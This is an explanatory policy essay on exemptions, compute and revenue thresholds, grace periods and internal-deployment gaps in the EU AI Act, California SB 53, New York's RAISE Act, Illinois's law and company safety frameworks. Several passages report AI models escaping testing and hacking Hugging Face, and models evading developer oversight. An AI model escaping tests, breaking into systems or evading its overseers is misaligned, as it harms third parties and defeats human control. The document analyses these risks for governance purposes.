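# Exemptions, carve-outs and grace periods in AI safety policies and laws

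## What an exception is and where AI rules contain them

An exception is any provision that releases someone from a duty that would otherwise apply. Rules on advanced AI contain many exceptions, both in AI companies' own published policies and in the laws that the European Union and three American states have passed since 2024. Both kinds of rules exempt some models, developers, uses or periods of time, and relax some duties when a stated condition holds. The protection these rules give depends about as much on their exceptions as on their duties, because even a strict duty has no effect if everyone is exempt from it.

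### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests its models for severe risks and what safeguards it applies at each level of capability. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and sixteen companies promised to publish such a policy at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve that had done so by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Typically, the company names a dangerous capability, such as giving a novice real help in building a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model reaches that level, the company has to tighten security around the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) and add measures that stop users from accessing the dangerous capability. Nine of the twelve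 frameworks also include conditions for holding back a release, and eight for halting development.

### The laws

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sorts AI by risk. It bans a few uses, regulates "high-risk" systems such as those employers and lenders use to assess people, and sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. That threshold is now under review, according to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*. The Act's *Article 55* requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect them against intruders.

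Article 55 gives little detail on how to comply, so a Code of Practice supplies it. Independent experts drafted the Code, and companies choose whether to sign. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a signatory can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code. A company that does not sign must show compliance another way. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must do this for transparency and copyright. Declining to sign is therefore not an exception, because the same legal duties still apply.

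California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was the first American state law aimed at frontier models, meaning general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. The statute, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold for these models at 10^26 training operations. Most duties fall on "large frontier developers", meaning frontier developers with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a short transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15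 days. Penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have forbidden the release of any model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating a rewrite, which she signed on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The rewrite, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), closely follows California's law. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, rather than California's 15 days, to a new office in New York's financial regulator. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million,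 or up to $3 million for later violations. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The engrossed bill for the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an outside firm every year to check its compliance. The developer and the firm may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. Governor JB Pritzker signed the law on 6 July 2026. Dunne (2026) points out in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* that no other American jurisdiction has such a requirement, and sees the three state laws as apparently coordinated.

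Lawmakers agree more on the duties than on who should bear them. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the think tank CSIS, compared nine proposals and frameworks and found that a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation recur throughout. They differ mostly in scope, with the European rules covering more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

The state laws also gave large developers a legal duty to follow the safety frameworks they write. The statutes list the topics that a framework must address but leave the level of protection largely to the company. So if a framework allows a safeguard to lapse under some condition, the developer can drop the safeguard when that condition is met and still comply with its framework.

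### Kinds of exception

Lawyers and policy writers use the vocabulary loosely. Seven kinds are worth keeping apart:

- A scope limit fixes what a rule is about. The RAISE Act applies only to frontier models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York.
- A threshold is a number below which a rule does not apply, such as 10^26 training operations or $500 million in revenue.
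- An exemption, or carve-out, takes a named class out of a rule that would otherwise reach it. New York exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state, to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.
- A conditional relaxation loosens a duty while a stated condition holds. California may designate a federal rule on incident reporting that is roughly as strict as its own or stricter. A developer that declares it will follow the federal rule, and does follow it, then counts as complying with the state one. If the two rules stop being equivalent, the state must withdraw the designation.
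- A waiver, or derogation, is permission to depart from a rule in a particular case. Large developers in New York owe the state a summary every three months of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. A developer can request another schedule, and the state office can agree to it.
- A grace period is a stretch of time in which a rule exists but need not yet be met. The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, while many of its main obligations begin in 2028, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig sets out in Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.
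- Grandfathering leaves products that existed before a rule under the older, weaker one. The AI Act has a temporary version. Providers that put a general-purpose model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Arendt's *AI Act*.

A party breaches a rule when it fails to meet a duty that applies to it, as when a developer skips a test that its framework requires. Relying on an exception is not a breach, because the exception removes the duty or replaces it with a lighter one.

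An amendment differs from an exception because it changes the rule itself. When New York dropped its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, it removed the duty for all developers rather than exempting some of them. The two can overlap. The 2026 "omnibus" law amended the AI Act partly by lengthening a grace period. The National Law Review reported that duties for stand-alone high-risk systems moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

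For company frameworks, the difference between amending a rule and using an exception to it matters in practice. A company can amend its framework before doing something the old version forbade, so that what would have been a breach becomes compliance. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. This duty does not apply when a developer invokes an exception already written into its framework, because the framework has not changed.

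### Why rules have exceptions

The most common reason for an exception is cost. A safety report that takes a few employees a month to prepare is a negligible expense for a company with billions in revenue but a serious burden for a start-up. California's legislators wrote that they wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also conceded that these companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risk and that new legislation might then be necessary, so the exception reflects a judgement about present risk and is open to revision.

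Rules also make exceptions for research because many of them assume a finished product with users, which an experiment doesn't have. The AI Act therefore excludes research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market, as the European Commission explains. Other exceptions reduce duplication. If a product-safety law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, the omnibus lets the Commission limit the overlapping requirements.

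Rules need exceptions for emergencies because nobody drafting a rule can foresee every case in which obeying it does harm. The European Union's omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), bans AI systems that produce intimate images of people without their consent, but its preamble allows for doctors who need such an image to diagnose or treat a patient unable to consent.

Another reason for exceptions is fairness to people who relied on the older rules or cannot yet know what the new ones require. A company that lawfully released a model in 2024 could not have documented its training to a standard written in 2025. Another, more awkward reason for the delay in the omnibus was that the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late. That is a fair reason to wait for the standards, but it does not by itself show how long the wait should be.

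### Abuse, intended use and honest dispute

Even an exception with a good reason behind it can be abused. Abuse here means use that satisfies the text of an exception but defeats its purpose. Conduct that does not satisfy the text is a breach rather than abuse. Use that serves the purpose is intended, however much money it saves the user, as when a start-up stays under a revenue threshold because it has few customers.

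Applying the definition requires knowing the purpose, which has to come from somewhere other than the clause itself. Laws often state it in their preambles and findings. When a company policy gives no reason for an exception, it is much harder to show that someone has abused it, because there is little to judge that use against.

Sometimes the text or purpose is unclear, and people can read it differently in good faith. The state laws already contain a usable test for this. They forbid materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but not statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The test requires both, so an honest but unreasonable statement fails it, as does a clever argument that its author does not believe.

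Suppose a law exempts models that universities train for research, to spare scholars the paperwork meant for large companies. A company pays a university to train its next commercial model. The university's staff publish two papers about the training, and the company sells access to the model. This arrangement may meet the wording of the exemption, since a university trained the model and research took place, but it defeats the purpose, because a commercial product reaches the public without the duties that the law attaches to commercial products. This is an abuse of the exemption even if the university's researchers were entirely sincere.

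Suppose a company's framework requires full safety testing before each release except for "minor updates", which it doesn't define. The company measures updates by how much extra training they took, publishes that method in advance, and releases a lightly retrained model without the full tests. Critics object that the model has become much better at hacking and that updates should be measured by capability. They may well be right, but this is an honest dispute because the company's reading is defensible and was made public in advance. The company would be abusing the exception if it split one large update into five small releases so that each counted as "minor".

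### How exceptions fail

One company abusing an exception is a limited problem, but an exception can also fail as a whole, even when nobody acts in bad faith.

An exception can end up covering activity the rule was written to catch, because activity can move into the exempt class after the exception is drafted. If a duty applies to releasing a model, keeping the model in-house becomes more attractive, and if it applies to companies above a certain size, work may move to smaller ones. The state laws block the simplest versions of this. They count affiliates' revenue, so a developer cannot escape by moving its income to a sister company, and they include later fine-tuning in the count of training operations.

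Relabelling is easier, because nothing has to move and only the system's description changes. The omnibus makes this possible where it clarifies when software counts as a "safety component", which is one of the ways a system can be classed as high-risk. The classification depends on the system's intended purpose as its provider determines it, and software meant solely for convenience or performance does not count. Most providers will describe their products accurately, but they choose the label and benefit from a milder one. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, Constantino and van der Linden (2025) similarly think the unclear limits of the Act's exemptions for research and open-source software invite misuse.

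People who benefit from an exception defend it against repeal. They know what they would lose, while the public that would gain from repeal is large and mostly unaware of the exception. An exception can also grow, since companies that outgrow it have reason to ask for it to be widened. The omnibus extended some measures that the AI Act had reserved for small operators to "small mid-caps", firms that had become too big to qualify. Its drafters argued that these firms face similar burdens, which may be true, but firms at the next size up will be able to make the same argument.

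There is still little evidence for any of the three in AI. As of early December 2026, the New York and Illinois laws have not yet taken effect, and the main reason to expect trouble is the incentives the texts create.

### Five questions to ask of an exception

The answers to five questions show how much leeway an exception gives: what triggers it, who decides that it applies, what duties remain for those who use it, how long it lasts, and who is told. Here they are for the internal-use summaries that large developers must provide in California and New York, and for New York's university exemption.

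| Question | California: another reporting schedule | New York: another reporting schedule | New York: university research |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers it? | The developer prefers a schedule other than every three months, and it is reasonable | The same | An accredited college or university in the state does academic research on AI models |
| Who decides? | The developer | The developer requests it and the state office must agree | The Act names nobody |
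| What duties remain? | Sending the summaries | Sending the summaries | None under the Act |
| How long does it last? | No stated end | No stated end | As long as the research does |
| Who is told? | A state office, in writing | A state office, in writing | Nobody |

The two scheduling clauses are worded almost identically, but a California developer can set its own timetable, while a New York developer has to persuade an official. The university exemption probably works well in most cases, but it leaves no record, so the state could not easily tell if a company had started using it to avoid the rules.

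## Thresholds and definitions that decide who is covered

Most AI developers fall outside the frontier AI laws because of the definitions at the front of each statute, not because of clauses labelled as exemptions. These definitions still act as exemptions, and a company outside them usually has no remaining duties and does not have to notify anyone. SB 53 has separate definitions for the models, developers and harms it covers.

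### SB 53's tests

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies only to foundation models, meaning models trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A model built solely to design proteins is therefore outside the law, however large. A foundation model becomes a "frontier model" if its training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. If a company uses 9 × 10^25 operations on the original run and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the model.

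A developer is covered from the start of training if it intends to use that much computing power. Only the computing power that the developer itself uses counts, so a company that lightly retrains someone else's frontier model probably doesn't become a frontier developer.

The $500 million revenue test for the full duties is based on a developer's gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including its affiliates' revenue. The civil penalties section applies only to large developers that meet this test, so a smaller developer that never publishes its transparency report breaks the law but does not risk a fine under that section.

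Revenue is also an imperfect measure of what a developer can afford. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors and train a model above the compute threshold before selling anything, and it would not have to publish a safety framework. If its revenue then passed $500 million in March 2027, the full duties would not begin until January 2028.

The harm test combines a scale (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident) with a list of conduct. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the model must contribute materially to the harm. A fall in share prices doesn't count as damage. In that incident, the model must also do one of the following:

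- give expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Some serious harms don't meet this test. Two hundred separate break-ins costing $20 million each would do $4 billion of damage, but none would reach the threshold on its own. A cyberattack in which a criminal directs the model at every step also seems to fall outside the test, since the criminal is a human overseeing it.

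### How other laws draw the lines

New York and Illinois now use the same numerical thresholds as California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as sharing one template, and the definitions in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* match California's almost word for word. New York's original test was based on what a developer spent on computing rather than what it earned, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains, so it would have covered a well-funded start-up with no sales.

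| | California, New York and Illinois today | New York as first passed | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing, or certain distilled models costing over $5 million | Presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Developers with the full duties | Revenue above $500 million | More than $100 million spent on computing for frontier models | Any size |
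| Harms | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Also includes violations of rights and large-scale manipulation |
| Who can add a smaller model? | The legislature | The legislature | The European AI Office |

The European threshold is ten times lower and less rigid. A model above it is presumed to pose systemic risk, but the provider can try to rebut that presumption. The AI Office can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria including the model's size, its training data, its results on capability tests and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users. A scientific panel can alert the office to models that fall below the threshold but may pose systemic risk.

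A threshold of 10^25 operations would cover many more models than one of 10^26. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI, which estimates how much computing power went into well-known models, listed three above 10^26 operations and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26.

### How the California bill became narrower

SB 53 followed a more ambitious bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He then appointed a working group of experts, and SB 53 was meant to put their advice into law.

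Legislators narrowed it considerably on the way. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), written for a hearing on 11 September 2025, lists the changes since the committee had last passed the bill. They include:

- raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million;
- dropping independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
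- cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removing models below the compute threshold;
- replacing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer with yearly advice to the legislature;
- adding the exclusions for public information and lost share value.

The analysis gives one reason for the whole list: "to address opposition concerns". It separately explains the two tiers of developer, saying that better-resourced companies should carry heavier duties while everyone above the compute threshold keeps some basic ones. It does not explain why the audits were dropped, though it notes that they had matched the working group's emphasis on independent evaluation, or why a revenue threshold of $500 million is better than one of $100 million. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that can incur it.

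Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. The bill probably had enough votes without the changes, since an earlier version had passed the Senate 37–0, but Newsom had vetoed one such bill and could have vetoed another. By August 2026, OpenAI, a former opponent, had asked California to strengthen the law after its models escaped testing and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026).

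The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted further changes to SB 53, argued that coverage should be based on a model's risk rather than its developer's size. They quoted the working group's warning that thresholds based on company size could miss small developers of risky models, such as China's DeepSeek, and catch big firms in other industries that were only trying out AI. The argument is sound, though large companies have an obvious interest in seeing smaller rivals regulated too. SB 53 addresses the concern about big firms in other industries by requiring a developer to meet a compute threshold as well as the size threshold, but this doesn't address the concern about small developers.

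Anthropic, which supported the bill, replied that smaller companies are less likely to build powerful models and should not be burdened unnecessarily. This is a reasonable argument for lighter duties but a weaker one for the lack of penalties, since a company that can pay for 10^26 operations can also afford to publish a short report.

### Public information and material contribution

SB 53 excludes two kinds of harm to which the model may have contributed little, and it also excludes lawful activity of the federal government. The New York law and the Illinois General Assembly's engrossed bill have the same exclusions.

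The exclusion for public information applies when people could already get the information in a model's output, in "a substantially similar form", from a public source other than a foundation model. It is based on marginal risk, the risk a model adds compared with a stated baseline. The working group suggested earlier technology, such as search engines, as the baseline. A model that repeats a passage anyone can find in a library adds little risk.

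Suppose a model gathers facts about a pathogen from thirty published papers, correctly resolves a contradiction between two of them and puts the steps in order. Every fact was public, but no public source contained the assembled plan. The exclusion is better read as not applying here, because its wording depends on the form of the information as well as its content, though a developer could argue that the information was accessible all along. The Assembly committee's analysis supports this reading by contrasting a search engine that points to material about deadly pathogens with a model that synthesises the material and guides the user.

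The phrase "other than a foundation model" prevents a developer from excusing its model on the grounds that a rival's model gives the same answer. This restriction may be weak, because if someone posts the rival's answer on a public forum, the forum is arguably a source other than a foundation model, and the statute does not specify whether the text's origin matters.

One exclusion covers harm that a model causes in combination with other software, if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, so the exclusion mostly confirms that a developer isn't responsible for every harm that involves its model. The statute doesn't define "materially".

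In one hypothetical case, a criminal group releases an automated attack program and leaves it to run. Ordinary hacking code breaks into hospital networks and locks their files, but it needs an employee's password, and a frontier model writes the emails that trick employees into giving theirs away. Every successful attack depends on one of these emails. But standard emails copied from older scams might have worked half as often, in which case the model roughly doubled the damage, or nearly as often, in which case it made little difference. If "materially" means that the harm needed the model's output, the developer has to plan for this risk. If it means that the model made the harm much more likely or much larger, whether the developer has to plan for it depends on how often the standard emails would have worked, which perhaps nobody has measured.

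The developer is the first to decide whether either exclusion applies. It chooses which scenarios its safety framework treats as catastrophic, and it need not report the ones it leaves out. The Attorney General could challenge that choice in court, but would first have to learn of it.

### The case for and against counting computation

A compute threshold is easy to apply because a developer can estimate the compute a training run will use before it begins, from the number of chips, their speed and how long they will run. Tests of dangerous capabilities come later and leave more room for argument, because the result depends on how hard the testers try. Computing power is also expensive, so the threshold exempts most small companies without individual review. Until recently, training compute was also a good guide to capability, since progress came mostly from larger training runs. Reason Foundation's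 *California's AI law works by staying narrow* defends SB 53's limited reach on the condition that California keeps its definition of the frontier up to date.

Developers have less room to dispute the number than outsiders do, because outsiders can only estimate it. The three models on Epoch AI's list came from xAI and OpenAI. None came from Anthropic, although its letter supporting SB 53 described the bill as governing "frontier AI developers like Anthropic", and its Mythos model had reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities by then. Mythos may have been below the threshold, or Epoch may not have had enough information to make an estimate.

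The more serious objection is that capability no longer follows training computation closely. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of text, in the training data. DeepSeek reported that the model underlying R1, its reasoning model of January 2025, had 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is about a thirtieth of California's threshold and a third of the European one. R1 nevertheless roughly matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best models available, on tests of mathematics and coding. Similarly, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, took less training computation than the company's GPT-4.5, released that February.

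Distillation makes training computation a less reliable measure of a model's capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, and the small model gains much of the larger one's skill at a fraction of the cost. DeepSeek did this with about 800,000 examples prepared using R1. One resulting model, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several benchmarks. SB 53 counts the computation used to train the small model but appears to ignore the computation that went into the larger one. The AI Act's preamble also counts the computation used to generate synthetic training data.

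New York's original law had a separate category for distilled models that cost more than $5 million in computing, according to JD Supra. The 2026 rewrite removed it. CSIS thinks the category might not have solved the problem, because developers could find other ways to make small models powerful. That is a good reason to avoid naming a technique in a statute, but New York put nothing more general in its place.

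A training threshold such as 10^26 operations also doesn't count the computation a model uses when it runs. Reasoning models do better on hard problems if they can work for longer. When ARC Prize tested OpenAI's o3 on its puzzles in December 2024, the model scored 76% on one setting and 88% on another that used 172 times as much computation.

Small models' good scores in mathematics show that low training compute has become weak evidence that a model is safe to ignore, though they don't prove that a small model could help kill 50 people. A compute threshold still makes sense as a first filter if the regulator can add models that fall below it, as the European AI Office can.

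California can change its definitions only slowly. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department took public comments on the definitions until June 2026 and must send the legislature its first recommendations by 1 January 2027. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that they are covered, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Capability tests do badly on the first two criteria, so the department may return to counting operations. Any change it recommends will need a new law.

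### What firms do near a regulatory line

No public evidence yet shows that an AI developer has kept a model just under a threshold. Carmakers have faced similar thresholds for decades, and economists have measured how they responded.

Japan's fuel-economy rules set easier targets for heavier cars, and the target drops in steps at particular weights. A car slightly below a step can therefore qualify for an easier target by gaining a few kilograms. Ito and Sallee (2018), in *The Economics of Attribute-Based Regulation*, examined the weights of new cars sold in Japan between 2001 and 2013. The cars clustered just above the steps, and when the government moved the steps, the clusters moved to the new ones, which makes coincidence or engineering convenience an unlikely explanation. Without the rules, weights should be spread fairly smoothly, so Ito and Sallee compared the actual distribution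 with a smooth one. They estimated that manufacturers had made about 10% of cars heavier because of the rules, by 110 kilograms on average. Heavier cars burn more fuel, so this worked against the purpose of the policy.

American manufacturers responded to a definition rather than a number. Federal rules set lower fuel-economy targets for "light trucks" than for cars (20.7 miles per gallon against 27.5 in 2001). A vehicle could qualify as a light truck if removing its seats left a flat floor for cargo. Chrysler's PT Cruiser, a small family car with removable rear seats, counted as one. Light trucks grew from about a fifth of new vehicles in 1975 to well over half. The definition explains only part of this growth, because many buyers wanted larger vehicles anyway, but it did reward manufacturers for designing cars that met it.

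An AI developer close to the threshold of 10^26 operations could avoid it more easily than a carmaker can redesign a car. It could stop training at 9.5 × 10^25, and the model would probably be almost as good. A company with little revenue would have little reason to do this, because it would avoid only a short report and some incident reporting. A company with revenue above $500 million would avoid much more, but only if none of its other models had crossed the threshold and it kept every later model below it too.

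The more likely problem may be that developers relabel their models to avoid the law. SB 53 covers only models "designed for generality of output", so a developer with a powerful system for chemistry or biology has a reason to call it specialised, even if it can do many other things. The developer knows best what it designed the model to do, and it can decide without telling the state that the law does not apply.

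## Models used only inside the company

Many duties in the frontier AI laws begin when a developer releases a model, so they don't apply to a model used only inside the company, even if it is far above every compute threshold. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making an AI system available only within the organisation that developed it. It differs from development because the system already does useful work, and from release because no outsider has access.

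A coding agent is in development while three researchers are still debugging it. It is deployed internally once hundreds of the company's engineers rely on it for their daily work, and released once customers can use it too. In practice, the line between development and internal deployment is often less clear, because the engineers' work with the agent may also produce data for its next round of training.

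Companies often deploy models internally before releasing them, and some models are never released. OpenAI had GPT-4 in-house for six months before releasing it (Pistillo 2026, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*). METR estimated in early 2026 that the best in-house models were on average about two months ahead of the best public ones.

### Why internal use can be riskier than release

Companies usually train a public model to refuse dangerous requests and add filters. For research, they often keep a "helpful-only" version that complies with any request. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were also running with reduced safeguards so that the company could fully test their hacking skills.

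In-house models can also have much more access than public ones. A public chatbot can't run code on its developer's servers, but an in-house research agent may read the company's private code, change some of it, start training runs and direct other AI systems. Some employees can rewrite the agent's instructions, so a malicious or careless employee could cause it to do harm.

AI research is probably the internal use with the widest consequences. By January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that AI wrote about 90% of the company's code and that its model Claude was very active in designing the next Claude. Kwon and Casper argue that private decisions about in-house models therefore shape what the public gets later, and when. A flaw could also carry over from one model to the next, for example if the first model writes the tests that its successor has to pass.

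Outsiders see little of how companies use internal models. Users, researchers and journalists find faults in public models whether or not the developer wants them to, but they cannot test models they have no access to.

Internal use has safety advantages. A company knows who its employees are and can log what they do, and a model that stays in-house is harder for criminals to reach. A limited internal rollout can also reveal problems before the public encounters them. In 2026, OpenAI halted staff access to a long-running model after a monitored rollout revealed behaviour its earlier tests had missed (Tarre, 2026, *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*). The rollout worked as a safeguard because OpenAI chose to monitor it and act on what it found.

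### Does the EU AI Act cover internal use?

Unlike California's law, the AI Act does not expressly mention internal deployment. Whether the Act covers models used only inside the company has mattered more since 2 August 2026, when the European Commission gained the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to them and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026).

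The fullest analysis comes from Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) summarises its first version, and Pistillo wrote the later one. Both call the question open but lean towards coverage. Their argument has five steps:

1. The Act applies to providers that put AI systems "into service" in the European Union, wherever the providers are based.
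2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use". The Act doesn't define "supply", but in other European product laws the word means roughly making something available, and under the Act no payment is necessary.
3. The definition of an AI system doesn't depend on who uses it. A developer that gives its staff in Dublin an in-house coding agent therefore puts that agent into service.
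4. A frontier model in internal use is nearly always part of such a system, because it needs an interface, tools and permissions to do much useful work.
5. Under recital 97, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, a provider that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service should be treated as having placed the model on the market. The duties for general-purpose models then apply.

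The last two steps matter most, because the developer would have little extra to do if the Act covered the agent but not the model inside it. Article 55's duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks apply to providers of models, and an in-house coding agent is probably not a "high-risk" system.

The Act applies to systems that a provider places on the market or puts into service, but to general-purpose models only when a provider places them on the market. Opponents of coverage can argue that legislators could have written "put into service" for both if they had wanted to reach models in internal use. Pistillo replies that legislators may have seen no need, because recital 97 already brings in any model that is part of a working system. He adds that, under the opponents' reading, the Act would oddly cover in-house systems built on narrow models but exempt those built on the more capable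 general-purpose ones. He concedes that this might fit the lighter treatment the Act gives general-purpose models elsewhere.

Models used only inside the company could also be covered if "placing on the market" is read broadly enough to include use in the provider's own business. Pistillo thinks this reading is possible but doubts it, because it would erase most of the difference between the two phrases.

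Under recital 97 of the EU AI Act, the duties for models do not apply when a provider uses its own model for purely internal processes, provided that those processes are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and that nobody's rights are affected. A model that tidies up the company's meeting notes would qualify, but one that writes most of the code for a product on sale probably would not. A model that designs its own successor is harder to classify, because the successor may become a product but is not yet on sale.

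The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that a recital can help interpret a rule but cannot override one. This weakens the arguments both for and against applying the Act to in-house models, since both depend on recital 97. A developer can't easily dismiss the sentence that brings its in-house model under the Act as mere preamble and then rely on the sentence that exempts it.

An American developer could most easily avoid the EU AI Act by limiting a model to staff outside the European Union. But the Act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the Union, so Pistillo suggests that it might apply if the developer shared the model's research results with its European staff. The developer could withhold those results, though this would disadvantage its European offices. It could also argue that the Act's research exclusions cover the model, although Pistillo reads them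 as too narrow to protect in-house work on commercial products.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) returned to the question after OpenAI reported that an "internal-only research model" had played the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš concludes that unreleased models may fall under the Act and that companies cannot assume they are exempt. Her conclusion seems right. The Act likely covers an in-house model that helps run a product in Europe, but coverage is much less certain for one that only does research.

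The dispute is mostly about models that companies never release. For a model they plan to release, the Code of Practice already expects signatories to assess systemic risks throughout its lifecycle, including development.

### What the American laws require

SB 53 deals with internal use directly, but separately from release. To "deploy" a model under the law means to make it available to a third party. The public transparency report is due when a developer deploys a new frontier model, so a model that stays in-house never needs one. Large frontier developers have other duties for internal use:

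- Their safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight.
- They must review those assessments when deciding to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

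Reports of critical safety incidents must also note whether the incident involved internal use. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report concerns, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so.

The statute doesn't define "extensively", which could refer to the number of employees using the model, the hours of use, the model's permissions or the importance of its work. If twelve researchers use a model to run thousands of experiments a day, the use is small by headcount but large by almost any other measure. The developer makes the first judgement and has a reason to prefer the measure that shows the least use.

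New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical duties, but a developer must also register with the state before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. The proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (AIREA), which senators introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy request a developer's code, training data and model weights. The bill would also ban deploying a model without complying, but it defines "deploy" as giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban would not cover a model that stays in-house.

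Kwon and Casper compared these texts with the European rules as they stood in January 2026 and found three gaps: unclear scope, assessments that do not keep up with changing systems, and regulators' lack of information.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Proposed federal AIREA | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: do the rules reach internal use? | Yes, for large developers, but "extensively" is undefined | The same, for models with a link to New York | On paper, but the ban applies only to release | Disputed |
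| Change: when must a developer look again? | By its own criteria, with regular summaries | The same | The bill treats deployment as a single event | When it has reasonable grounds to think its safety case is materially undermined |
| Information: how does the regulator find out? | Summaries, incident reports, whistleblowers | Registration, summaries, incident reports | By asking developers it already knows about | Safety framework, serious-incident reports |

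The second gap is particularly wide for in-house systems. A company has to keep the models it sells fairly stable because customers build on them, but it can retrain an in-house model every day and keep adding tools. Kwon and Casper describe a system that passes an assessment in January and then changes a little each day. By March it may be far more capable, even though no single change met the company's definition of a substantial one. The company might mention this in its next summary, but it would report its conclusions without the test results behind them, and neither state has a way to check those conclusions independently.

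The third gap can undermine the federal bill's power to request model weights. Officials would learn far more from weights than from a summary, but they can't request them from a developer they have never heard of. New York's register partly solves this by identifying developers, though it does not list their in-house models. In Europe, the Code requires a detailed report when a provider places a model on the market. If recital 97 means that an in-house model counts as placed on the market, the provider would seem to owe that report too, so what regulators learn about in-house models depends on the same unsettled argument.

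The revenue threshold in the state laws leaves another gap, because a well-funded developer with few sales does not have to provide internal-use summaries. If it also releases no models, it never has to publish a transparency report, and it has almost no duties left under either law except to report critical safety incidents.

### What companies require of themselves

The state laws leave the level of protection to each company's safety framework, so the frameworks largely determine what happens before employees get a new model. The companies' main concern about internal use has been AI research. In the versions that Pistillo compares, Anthropic's test was whether a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, while Google DeepMind considered whether a model could speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. OpenAI also tracked whether a system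 could speed up AI research, including research on itself.

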